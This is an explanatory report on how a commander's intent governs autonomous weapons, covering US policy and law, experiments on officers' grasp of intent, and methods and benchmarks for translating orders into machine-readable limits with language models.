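Some evidence suggests that project requirements don't always reflect policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

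Ten projects are too few to show how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. Still, the survey suggests that understaffing is one reason for the gap. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

### After the memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. Searches up to early December found no report of a new directive, so unless the Pentagon has replaced the text without publicity, the 2023 clause on intentions remains in force.

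The memorandum doesn't settle whether the clause will survive. According to an Associated Press story carried as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That supports the commander's authority, but a weapon that took orders only from the right people could still misapply them, for example by attacking the wrong vehicle. The White House text also keeps commanders accountable as AI develops, but in a passage about Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

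Other parts of US policy have moved towards greater autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly. Bloomberg reporters read the revision, and their account, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes its vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that commanders remain in charge. If software begins to initiate attacks, commanders will have to settle more of their intent beforehand, and the clause will matter more.

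The directive covers only weapon systems, so the clause may not apply to a program that finds targets and recommends them to a gunner. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including software that combines sensor data and selects targets. If the update did this, the developers of that software would also have to fit it to commanders' intentions.

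### Why the law looks to the commander

International law is another reason to start with the commander. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

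At Orlo, the battalion commander plans and decides on the attack, perhaps with some of her staff, and with the corporal if she leaves the timing to him. The engineers affected what the drone might hit, but they didn't plan this attack and couldn't have checked this road.

The rule on excessive harm also requires weighing an attack's military advantage against the danger to civilians, which nobody can do without knowing the attack's purpose. Destroying a tank on the culvert may be worth much more than destroying it where it stands, because it would block three others and keep the enemy away from the supply column. The commander states the purpose of the attack in her intent.

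Command responsibility is a separate doctrine. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control if the crimes resulted from her failure to control those forces properly, she knew or should have known about the crimes, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

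The doctrine is hard to apply to a weapon because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. It would apply to the commander if she ignored signs that the corporal was using the drone to hunt civilians, but if the drone misidentified a bus, there might have been no crime for her to prevent. The United States avoids this problem by treating the commander as responsible for her own decision to use the weapon, since machines "are not intervening moral agents". Whether the weapon's developers should also be held responsible is a separate question.

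Both bodies of law place duties mainly on the person who decides to attack, so she has a strong claim to a weapon that keeps to her decision. It doesn't follow that her intent should override a safety limit that someone else set. A commander who must take precautions also has a reason to want such limits, provided she knows about them.

### Why it suits engineers

Engineers have practical reasons to favour the same standard. The military pays for the weapon, writes its specification and decides whether to accept the result, so a contractor that substituted its own idea of a good attack would probably lose the contract.

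But the customer in this sense is a large institution. According to the US Department of Defense, combatant commanders pass their needs to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assesses the requirements for autonomous weapons. These officers are trying to anticipate what commanders in general will want, but the commander at Orlo may want something else.

Conformity with a stated intent is also easier to test than good judgement. Two testers may disagree about whether a strike was worth the danger to a nearby farm, but they should agree on whether the drone crossed its boundary. The Pentagon's AI principles also give engineers a reason to test against stated intent, since they call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses.

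This is a good reason to prefer stated limits to an instruction such as "act ethically", but a weaker reason to prefer intent to human control. Testers can also measure some aspects of control, such as how quickly an operator can cancel an attack. There is also a risk that engineers will concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. A boundary or a deadline is easier to write into a contract than "keep the fighting away from the hospital", which takes more interpretation.

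### When a weapon does what the commander intended

An attack can be unlawful even when the weapon does exactly what its commander intended. This is clearest when a commander orders an attack on ambulances, but it can also happen when the commander is conscientious.

Suppose the north road is empty at 04:50, and she reasonably judges that a strike at the culvert will harm no civilians. At 05:45 a group of refugees stops to rest at the culvert. Brigade has given permission, and the drone has enough battery. At 05:53 it hits the right target, the lead tank, at the place and time she wanted, and the strike kills thirty of the refugees.

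The directive partly deals with this, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes unlawful collateral damage. Officials could therefore classify the strike as unintended even though the tank was the intended target. That would help an inquiry, but it wouldn't help the drone recognise the refugees.

The United States replies that legal judgement belongs to people. The commander must apply the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets and on proportionate harm, and she and the operators remain accountable however sophisticated the weapon is. Since no rule requires a machine to make these assessments, the United States sees no gap in accountability. On this view, the commander in the Orlo case should have asked at 04:50 how likely refugees were to use the road, and then shortened the search or kept the corporal watching.

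That is a good answer to who should have prevented the deaths, but a less satisfactory one for attacks already under way. Article 57 requires people to cancel or suspend such an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the civilian harm will be excessive, and without a live picture of the culvert, no one will be able to tell. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a related warning in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that people will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians if they can't foresee or contain what an autonomous weapon does.

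A defender of the American position can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. That argument is most convincing when the commander's judgement is still fresh at the moment of the strike. A shell is in the air for only a minute or two, but the drone may search for an hour, so the argument's strength depends largely on the limits of time and area she sets.

### Intent or control

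The ICRC, many governments and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots base their positions on human control. After the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the ICRC called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

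The United States objected in 2018 that people mean too many different things by "control". An operator may control every part of a weapon yet approve its recommendations by reflex. Existing treaties protect civilians by limiting whom armies may attack and what harm they may cause, and control is at most a way to comply with those limits.

It also argued that taking control away from a person can serve his intentions. Its example was a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then hands it back to the pilot. The example works because practically every pilot wants to avoid the crash, and the engineers could know that years in advance. They couldn't have known in the same way whether a commander at Orlo would prefer to hit a tank at 05:46 or seven minutes later.

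The United States also objected that new technology would soon make any international standard obsolete. Directive 3000.09 is evidence against this, at least for standards as general as its own. Its clause on intentions lasted ten years before the department revised it, mainly by adding more limits. But a treaty would be much harder to amend than a Pentagon directive, so the objection is stronger against detailed technical rules.

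In practice, the two approaches often lead to the same requirements. The US directive includes limits on time and area, realistic testing, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off, and supporters of human control want these too. The remaining disagreement is largely about prohibitions. An approach based on intent can allow a weapon that targets individual soldiers if it reliably does what a lawful commander wants. The ICRC would ban that weapon even if it met this condition. The Orlo drone attacks vehicles, so it would probably escape that ban, but it could still fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons if nobody understood how rain affected its camera.

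The UN group's recent phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the American term, "judgement", with its rival, "control". "Context-appropriate" also resembles the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the United States had defended as deliberately flexible. The wording may have helped states agree, but each can still read it as support for its own policy.

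Before the review conference, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure.

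The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 countries had backed at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier, A News reported.

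## How well human subordinates grasp a commander's intent

US policy calls for autonomous weapons to carry out their commanders' intent. Armies have long expected the same of human subordinates, who usually share the commander's language, training and profession. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) studied how well US Army commanders communicate their intent to subordinates who must act on it later and elsewhere. When events upset the plan, the subordinates did what their commander expected only about a third of the time.

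### What a commander leaves unsaid

The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann explain part of the difficulty by dividing intent into explicit and implicit. Explicit intent is what a commander communicates openly, through orders, discussion and answers to questions. Implicit intent is what she leaves unsaid, because spelling it out would take too long, and expects her subordinates to understand anyway. Stouffer and Farley (2008), in *Command Intent*, collect research on the idea, including a chapter on the three layers of implicit intent:

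- Personal: what people have learned from their own experience. The company commander at Orlo may remember an exercise in which trucks sank at a ford, and check the riverbed before he sends for the column.
- Military: doctrine and traditions about how to run an operation. An order to "hold" a crossing doesn't need to list the posts he must set up on both banks, because his training covers that.
- Cultural: a society's norms and moral values. Nobody has to write that he may not use townspeople as a shield.

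Pigeau and McCann draw these layers as a pyramid with explicit intent as its small tip and culture as its base. They think larger layers have more influence. This is plausible, but the chapter notes that no prior evidence supports such an orderly ranking. The layers also overlap, since armies come from the cultures around them.

The chapter also warns against a circular argument. If researchers infer shared intent only from how well people work together, they cannot then use it to explain why those people work well together. They need a separate way to measure how much of the intent people share.

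A commander can state some of the implicit part. The psychologist Gary Klein lists things she can add to a bare procedure, including the goals, the rationale for the plan and the constraints on it. He also writes of "anti-goals", meaning outcomes she doesn't want. The Orlo order contains goals, and its line about the hospital is close to an anti-goal. But the commander never explained why she would value a wreck on the culvert more than one anywhere else on the road.

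Commanders often write intent statements that are too long and contain the wrong things. Holder's 2017 review for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reports that Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often departed from doctrine in content and structure. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer blames poor results in company exercises on lengthy guidance that blurred the line between the intent and the plan.

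During an exercise, one US brigade commander wrote a long statement that gave each unit its own tasks, which left his subordinates little room to adapt. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the mission at a later briefing, he gave a much shorter answer that explained what mattered and why. He pointed to a single job and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another task force wouldn't get through.

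### Testing intent when the plan fails

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, ran his experiment with four active-duty battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to their battalion commander.

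An investigator read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something stopped the company from completing its task, but the company could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's statement contained enough information to guide a response.

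The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then faced the same surprises on video, thinking aloud as they decided. Finally, the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their own. Sixteen company commanders with two surprises each made 32 episodes, which Shattuck and Woods analysed as follows:

| Result | Episodes |
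|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |
| The actions matched, but only because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| The battalion commander accepted a substantially different action because the officer was "thinking along the right lines" | 3 |
| The actions genuinely matched | 11 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 responses as matches, or 53 per cent. The well-known figure of 34 per cent includes only the 11 genuine matches. Holder gives slightly lower percentages, 52 and 32, which don't fit these counts.

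Shattuck and Woods had good reason to exclude the three lucky matches, but excluding the other three is harder to defend. In Stouffer and Farley's collection, Keith Stewart observes that the experiment seems to have tested whether subordinates chose their superior's own course of action, though a different one could still have fallen within the intent. Suppose the company commander at Orlo found the bridge gone and called for engineers to build a floating one, while his superior expected him to use the ford. Shattuck's method could count that as a mismatch even if the column got across. Restoring the other three episodes raises the rate to 14 in 32, or 44 per cent, and some of the 15 rejected responses might also have served the intent.

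The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 52 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They weren't independent, because each company commander supplied two and each battalion commander judged eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The officers all came from one army in the 1990s, and Shattuck tested them only on situations in which the plan no longer told them what to do, so his result doesn't mean that officers misunderstand two out of three orders.

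The recordings point to several causes of failure. Company commanders who matched their superior first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, then referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the statement, but some also made tactical mistakes, such as starting a move they had no time to finish. Others waited for more information, overlooked reports they already had, or stuck to their assigned task while a nearby crisis threatened the larger plan. Sometimes the two commanders understood a term such as "delay" differently. A clearer statement might have prevented that confusion, but not the errors in timing.

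### Recognising what the commander wants

Other researchers have asked people to recognise a commander's intent without choosing an action. Stouffer and Farley's collection describes a multinational headquarters exercise in which Andrew Leggatt gave more than 100 participants true and false statements about what the commander wanted. They judged about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing.

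Leggatt found that teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that rejecting false statements may depend more on implicit intent, since orders cover what a commander wants more than what she doesn't. This is still a guess, because the people involved generally felt that the statements didn't probe implicit intent enough. Participants from countries where English isn't the main language scored lower but were just as confident as the rest.

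In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) used similar statements in a US–Singaporean peace-enforcement experiment. One group had video conferencing, shared maps and other advanced tools. The other had little beyond text chat, email and a shared drive, and spent a lot of time meeting face to face. The researchers expected the better-equipped group to do better.

They scored each person's ability to tell true statements from false ones with a measure called *d′*:

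*d′* = *z*(share of true statements called true) − *z*(share of false statements called true)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means the person is only guessing. The group with basic tools averaged 1.35 and the better-equipped group 0.49. For someone with no bias towards either answer, those scores correspond to about 75 and 60 per cent correct. Yet the two groups were about equally confident.

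The groups differed in other ways that could explain the result, so it doesn't show that meetings work better than software. About two-thirds of the group with basic tools had experience of stability operations such as peacekeeping, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who answered the question in the other group. The commanders also had different styles, and the more successful one gave one staff member the sole job of making sure everyone understood his intent. The statements tested people's knowledge of the situation as well as their understanding of the intent.

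Subordinates who agree with each other may still share a misunderstanding of the commander's intent, so their agreement can be as misleading as their confidence. In an Australian experiment that Stewart reviews, Peter Murphy asked commanders and their subordinates to rank four possible responses by how well they fitted the commander's intent. In one scenario, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior.

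### Back-briefs, rehearsals and training

Armies try to catch such mistakes before the fighting starts. In a back-brief, subordinates explain their plans so the commander can check whether they understood her. In a rehearsal, commanders and staff work through the operation, often moving forces across a model of the terrain while an intelligence officer plays the enemy. Holder also lists visits to subordinate units and joint trips to look at the ground, but there is often not enough time for all of these.

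Shattuck's company commanders had all given back-briefs before they faced the surprises, but a lot of disagreement remained. He had no comparison group that skipped the back-briefs, so nobody can tell how much they helped. An ordinary back-brief can miss a misunderstanding because it covers the plan as everyone expects it to unfold. The company commander at Orlo could present a perfect plan for taking the bridge without revealing what he would do if the enemy blew it up. Shattuck and Woods suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations, so his superior could ask him that question directly.

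Shattuck also proposed turning his experiment into a training exercise. The battalion's executive officer would invent the surprises, record how the commander and each subordinate reasoned about them, and then bring the participants together to compare recordings. All four battalion commanders in the original experiment found it worthwhile. Their response is encouraging, but it doesn't show that subordinates matched their commanders more often afterwards.

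Working together longer may help less than expected. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those with more time did better. But he studied only sixteen officers, so he could easily have missed a real effect.

Changing the statement itself has more direct experimental support. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared statements prescribing courses of action with ones setting out priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost. People who received the priorities interpreted the intent more consistently and adapted better. This fits what Shattuck and Woods saw in the battalions they studied, where the "method" part of the statement often gave one detailed path that was no help once something unexpected blocked it. At Orlo, the commander could write that getting the column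 across matters more than holding any particular crossing, and that protecting the hospital matters more than speed.

### What the human record implies for machines

If trained officers need more than the written statement, a machine probably will too. Holder concludes that a robot would need supporting information such as the plan, the terrain and the rules of engagement. In 2017 he didn't expect robots to be able to use much implicit knowledge soon, so people would have to write the important parts as rules, such as always giving priority to casualties. Today's language models learn from large amounts of text and may pick up some military conventions without anyone writing rules for them. Holder also asked how much of what soldiers learn by living with doctrine a machine could learn by reading it. That is still a good question, and it is separate from the problem of putting a particular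 commander's intent into a form a machine can use.

Machines could exceed Shattuck's 34 per cent, because several of his officers failed for reasons that had little to do with guessing what their superior wanted. Software can quickly calculate whether a company has time to move, and stress won't make it overlook a report. But it may also make mistakes that no captain would, such as taking "keep the fighting away from the hospital" as a reason to block ambulances on their way there. Researchers could give software the same kind of test with hundreds of surprises instead of two. They should ask the commander whether each response would have served her intent, as well as whether it matched her own choice.

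### What an officer knows and a developer doesn't

The company commander at Orlo had much the same training as his superior, uses the same doctrinal terms, and can ask her questions the evening before. Most importantly, he knows by 04:30 that the bridge is gone. Even so, he has to apply an intent she formed in one situation to another, which Shattuck and Woods see as a common source of misunderstanding. The developer who wrote the drone's software two years earlier had no statement to interpret, because the commander had no mission yet.

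Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, an early kind of AI that applied specialists' knowledge to problems. In 78 per cent of cases, the technicians could solve the problem correctly only by departing from the path the system's designers had planned. The designers couldn't anticipate every local condition, so the technicians had to fill the gaps with their own knowledge, but an autonomous weapon may have nobody beside it to fill them.

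If Shattuck was right that time served together made little difference to how well subordinates understood intent, never having met the commander may be the smallest of the developer's disadvantages. A company can fix some of the others by hiring former officers, who can explain what "hold" and "delay" mean and what commanders usually want at a river crossing. But these officers can't know that a particular commander will prefer to stop the tanks at a culvert, because during development neither they nor the commander have seen the road.

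## How a commander's intent is put into a form a machine can act on

The battalion commander at Orlo can tell a captain to keep the fighting away from the hospital and trust him to judge the distance. A drone's software needs the hospital's coordinates, a minimum distance in metres, and a rule for what the drone does when it reaches that limit. Someone has to supply these before launch, which means interpreting what she wrote.

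### From an order to an action

The work falls roughly into seven steps, and something can go wrong at each.

| Step | At Orlo | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the intent | The commander writes that the enemy reserves must stay out of the town. | She doesn't mention the culvert, because she assumes everyone has seen it on the map. |
| Extract tasks and limits | A staff officer, or a language model, lists "block the north road" and "avoid the hospital". | The list omits a task the order only implies, such as watching the farm track beside the road. |
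| Encode them | The corporal enters a search area, a target type and a ring around the hospital. | He picks "tracked vehicle" from a menu, which also covers bulldozers. |
| Plan | The software chooses a flight path and a moment to strike. | Its scoring rewards destroyed tanks and ignores where they stop. |
| Confirm back | The commander looks over the plan on a tablet. | The summary is simpler than the code behind it, or she has thirty seconds to read it. |
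| Act | The drone searches the road. | The camera mistakes a tractor for a tank, or a truce begins. |
| Ask or stop | The drone nears a limit and radios for instructions. | Nobody answers, or the drone fails to detect that it has reached the limit. |

Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to catch because, once the staff have a list of tasks, people tend to check the machine against the list and may never go back to what the commander meant.

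The more a commander leaves open, the more translation a machine needs. Holder sorts the things soldiers might ask of a robot into seven types, roughly in order of difficulty. "Go to this waypoint and watch" needs only a list of commands, a route and a map. "Go there covertly" needs software that can connect "covertly" with terrain and lines of sight. "Search these buildings for threats" needs knowledge of what counts as a threat and where threats usually hide. Someone must also decide whether the robot should be 70 or 90 per cent sure that an alley is clear before it moves on. In the last type, the robot is given an end state and little further human input, and it needs a model of risk and reward. Holder thinks "search these buildings" is the first of these commands to test how a robot handles intent, since easier ones leave too little to interpret. He didn't expect robots to have authority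 to use lethal force, which he thought would require far more reasoning about targets and bystanders.

### The choice as a formula

Engineers can write the planning step as a search for the plan with the highest expected mission value, among the plans that keep the risk of breaking each limit below a set maximum:

Choose the plan *π* in *Π* that maximises E[*V* | *π*, *b*],

subject to P(*B*ᵢ | *π*, *b*) ≤ *ε*ᵢ for every limit *i* from 1 to *n*.

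The upright bar means "given".

| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| *π* | A plan: what the drone will do in each situation it might meet, including silence on the radio | The software searches for it |
| *Π* | All the plans the drone could carry out | The developer, through the hardware and software |
| *V* | Mission value: a number for how good each outcome is | The commander, through her purpose and end state, but the developer decides which outcomes can have a number |
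| E[…] | The average of *V* over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is | The developer, whose model supplies the probabilities |
| *b* | The drone's estimate of the situation, such as where the tanks are | The developer's sensors and software, plus whatever the staff load before launch |
| *i* and *n* | The label of each limit, and how many there are | The commander, the state and the developer can each add limits |
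| *B*ᵢ | The event that the drone breaks limit *i* | Whoever imposes the limit, though the developer writes the test for it |
| P(…) | The probability of that event | The developer's model |
| *ε*ᵢ | The highest acceptable probability of breaking limit *i* | The commander for her own limits and the state for its limits, unless they leave the developer's default in place |

*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) describes an early attempt to fill in some of these terms by training a language model to turn a strategy written in ordinary language into goals, which belong in *V*, and constraints, which become the limits.

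Suppose brigade has approved a strike on the north road, and the drone took off late enough for its battery to last past 05:53. The commander gives a value of 100 to a wreck that blocks the culvert and 30 to destroying the lead tank where it stands. The software estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if the drone strikes now and 60 per cent if it waits, because the tanks might turn off before the culvert. If a failed strike is worth nothing, the expected value is 27 for striking now and 60 for waiting, so the drone should wait.

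Adding a limit on harm to civilians can change the drone's plan even when the commander's written order stays the same. The software estimates the chance of harming someone at 1 per cent on the open road and 4 per cent at the culvert, where travellers often rest. If *ε* for this limit is 5 per cent, the drone still waits. If *ε* is 2 per cent, the culvert plan is ruled out and the drone strikes at 05:46. Given the same order, a developer who knew nothing about culverts might have set *V* at one point per destroyed tank. Waiting would then score 0.6, against 0.9 for striking at 05:46, and the drone would strike at 05:46 under either limit.

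Setting *ε* to zero for a serious limit may leave staying on the ground as the only plan that passes, because camera readings are never certain. Small allowances also add up. With ten independent limits and a 2 per cent risk of breaking each, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent.

The larger problem is that P is an estimate. If the developer's model has no data on refugees, it may estimate the risk at 1 per cent when the true risk is 10 per cent. A commander who sets *ε* at 2 per cent limits only the estimated risk, so how much this protects people depends on how accurate the developer's estimate is.

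### Key tasks loaded before launch

The simplest approach is to encode only a small part of the commander's intent. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that drones need a version of commander's intent because jamming cuts them off from their operators. He would start with the key tasks, which are the easiest part to turn into instructions because they are discrete and well defined.

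In his fictional case, a unit is looking for enemy weapons that its staff have listed in order of importance. It launches small camera drones, and jamming soon cuts the link. Each drone then reverts to the key tasks its operators loaded beforehand. It visits search areas in a fixed order and compares what its camera detects with the list. If the enemy has jammed GPS as well, the drone works out its position by using motion sensors and mapping its surroundings. When it finds a match, it calculates the target's grid reference and flies back towards where it lost the link, then on towards its operator, until it can send its report and receive a new task.

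This approach is easy to explain to a commander and easy to test, because the drone interprets nothing in flight. However, it handles a lost link much better than it handles an outdated plan. If the enemy reserves approach Orlo by a farm track to the east, a drone with three search areas on the north road will keep searching the north road. Shattuck's company commanders had similar trouble with intent statements that gave only one path. The reports from Corbett's drone can also be out of date, since a tank may have moved a kilometre by the time the drone is back in radio range.

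Corbett's drone never needs to fire, but he accepts that the coordinates it sends will probably lead other units to attack, so a false match could still kill people unless somebody checks it first. He says that the necessary parts exist separately but that no military system yet combines them.

### Order languages, ontologies and logic

People can also write orders in a language that machines can read. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, describes one called Coalition Battle Management Language. This language uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data, so that command systems, simulators and automated forces can process the same orders and reports. According to the workshop report, the language focuses on conveying a commander's intent.

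An order in a language of this kind might have a field for each part: drone 3; block; the north road from the mill to the culvert; until 05:50; in order to protect the crossing. Separate fields would keep the deadline from being processed as the place. But "in order to protect the crossing" has no effect unless the drone's software can reason about crossings, and a simple drone would store the words without using them.

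An ontology supplies some of what is missing. It defines the kinds of thing in a field and how they relate, for example that "block" is a task, that every task has someone to carry it out, and that a hospital is a protected place. Hepworth and colleagues suggest building on Onto4MAT, an ontology for teams of people and machines that can represent decisions, roles, effects, constraints and the reasons for them. They also point to JSwarm, a language for guiding swarms of robots that its designers modelled on Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language, but see it as only a first step in linking doctrinal phrases to the representations computers need.

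An agreed vocabulary would help with words such as "delay", which some of Shattuck's officers understood differently from their superiors, but the commander has to learn the definitions. If she uses "delay" in her own sense, the software will apply the official one, whereas a human subordinate might have looked puzzled and so warned her.

Robotics researchers also use formal logic. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) reviews planners that work with linear temporal logic, which expresses what must always be true and what must eventually become true. "The warhead is never armed outside the boundary" translates easily:

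always not (armed and outside the boundary)

Once a rule is written in logic, software can check before launch whether a plan obeys it, at least in the developer's model of the world. "Keep the fighting away from the hospital" can't be written in logic until somebody decides what counts as fighting and how far "away" is. Having to decide this before the battle is useful, provided the commander does it. If only an engineer knows the notation, the engineer may end up choosing the distance for the commander.

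### Language models as translators

Few commanders will write temporal logic, so researchers have turned to language models to translate their intent. In an early military experiment, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used versions of GPT-4 to plan an attack across a river in a modified copy of the video game *StarCraft II*. The model was given short passages of doctrine, the mission, a description of four bridges and a list of the units on both sides. It returned a plan in JSON, a labelled text format, with one command for each of 16 friendly units. A command could tell a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy.

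The researchers then gave two rounds of fixed feedback, such as telling the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. On average, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. Even without feedback, the text-only version on average outscored the earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. But the language model's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit had to follow its opening command to the end, whereas the human expert could adjust throughout.

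Because the game is mostly deterministic, the fifty runs provide evidence closer to that of five plans for each version. The score also did not measure intent. A side gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy it destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit it lost or that retreated over a bridge. This score was the experiment's *V*, and it left out civilians and the reason for crossing the river. The mission text also gave the model tasks without a reason for them. The experiment therefore shows that a model could turn tasks into workable commands and accept corrections, but not, as it concludes, that the plans matched the commander's intent. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark of military decisions, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating old mistakes about attrition, and that tests should also cover legal and ethical limits.

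More recent designs start from the written order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, along with the tasks the order specifies. The model would also infer tasks the order leaves out, such as securing a road so the unit can reach its objective. These jobs differ a lot in difficulty.

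Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested twenty language models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads everything available and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, including an order from above, intelligence reports and the commander's initial guidance. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items on what a good analysis should include or avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the models in the main test, the share of required points that they included varied with the kind of work:

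| What the model had to do | Share included |
|---|---|
| Report something that one document states | 58% |
| Combine facts from several documents | 49% |
| Infer a judgement that no document states | 33% |
| Identify constraints | 72% |
| Identify the higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Identify points at which the commander must decide | 38% |
| Identify information the commander still needs | 31% |

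One scenario involved a US operation to protect civilians in Cuba. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one part of its analysis and called for publishing evidence of killings in another. The analysis contained every fact needed to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach, but it never explained this.

About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which makes confirming the plan later harder because a commander reading a summary is much less likely to notice a missing task than a wrong sentence. The models also made three to five serious mistakes per analysis, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving them more computing time to reason made little consistent difference.

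The 33 per cent for inferred judgements and the 34 per cent of Shattuck's episodes in which officers genuinely matched their commander measure different things. Shattuck tested what officers would do after a surprise, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested what models wrote beforehand. No human planners wrote analyses for comparison, so nobody knows how a real staff would score. Another language model graded the analyses, and where a majority of four trained planners agreed on a sampled verdict, it matched them 78 per cent of the time. The models were limited to 3,000 words, and some, including GPT-6 Astra, did better without the limit. However, every model showed the gap between reading and inferring, so it is probably real.

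### Checking the translation

Software can catch some errors in what a language model writes. *One For All* (2025), a paper on farm robots, has a language model draft only the sequence of tasks and checks the draft against a fixed XML template. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), an operator who can't write logic describes a drone mission in English, and a language model writes the rules. A compiler rejects any rule that breaks the grammar of the logic and can send the error back to the model for another attempt.

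A rule can be grammatical and still wrong. If a commander wants a machine to stay at least 500 metres from a hospital, a rule written as "stay at most 500 metres from the hospital" will still compile. A sample plan in the instructions for COA-GPT has a small error of this kind, where the entry for an aviation unit contains a command with an infantry unit's number.

*IFPV* (2026) has language models produce plans that satisfy explicit limits on space, resources and coordination, then runs the plans against a simulated adversary. The simulation should expose a plan that meets these limits but loses the battle, though it is less likely to expose one that wins by pursuing something the commander didn't want.

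To measure whether a translation preserves meaning, testers need to know the right answer in advance. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a study of spacecraft rendezvous, starts with an exact mission specification and uses fixed templates, with no language model involved, to turn it into an English command. It then gives the command to a language model and compares the output with the original specification. An army could test orders in the same way. But templates produce tidier English than a tired officer does, and the method assumes that the words contain everything the commander meant, which was not true at Orlo, where the commander left out the culvert.

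The commander still has to confirm the result. If one language model writes both the code and the plain-English summary, the summary may describe what she asked for even where the code does something else. Generating the summary from the code by fixed rules would be safer, because an error in the code would then appear in the summary.

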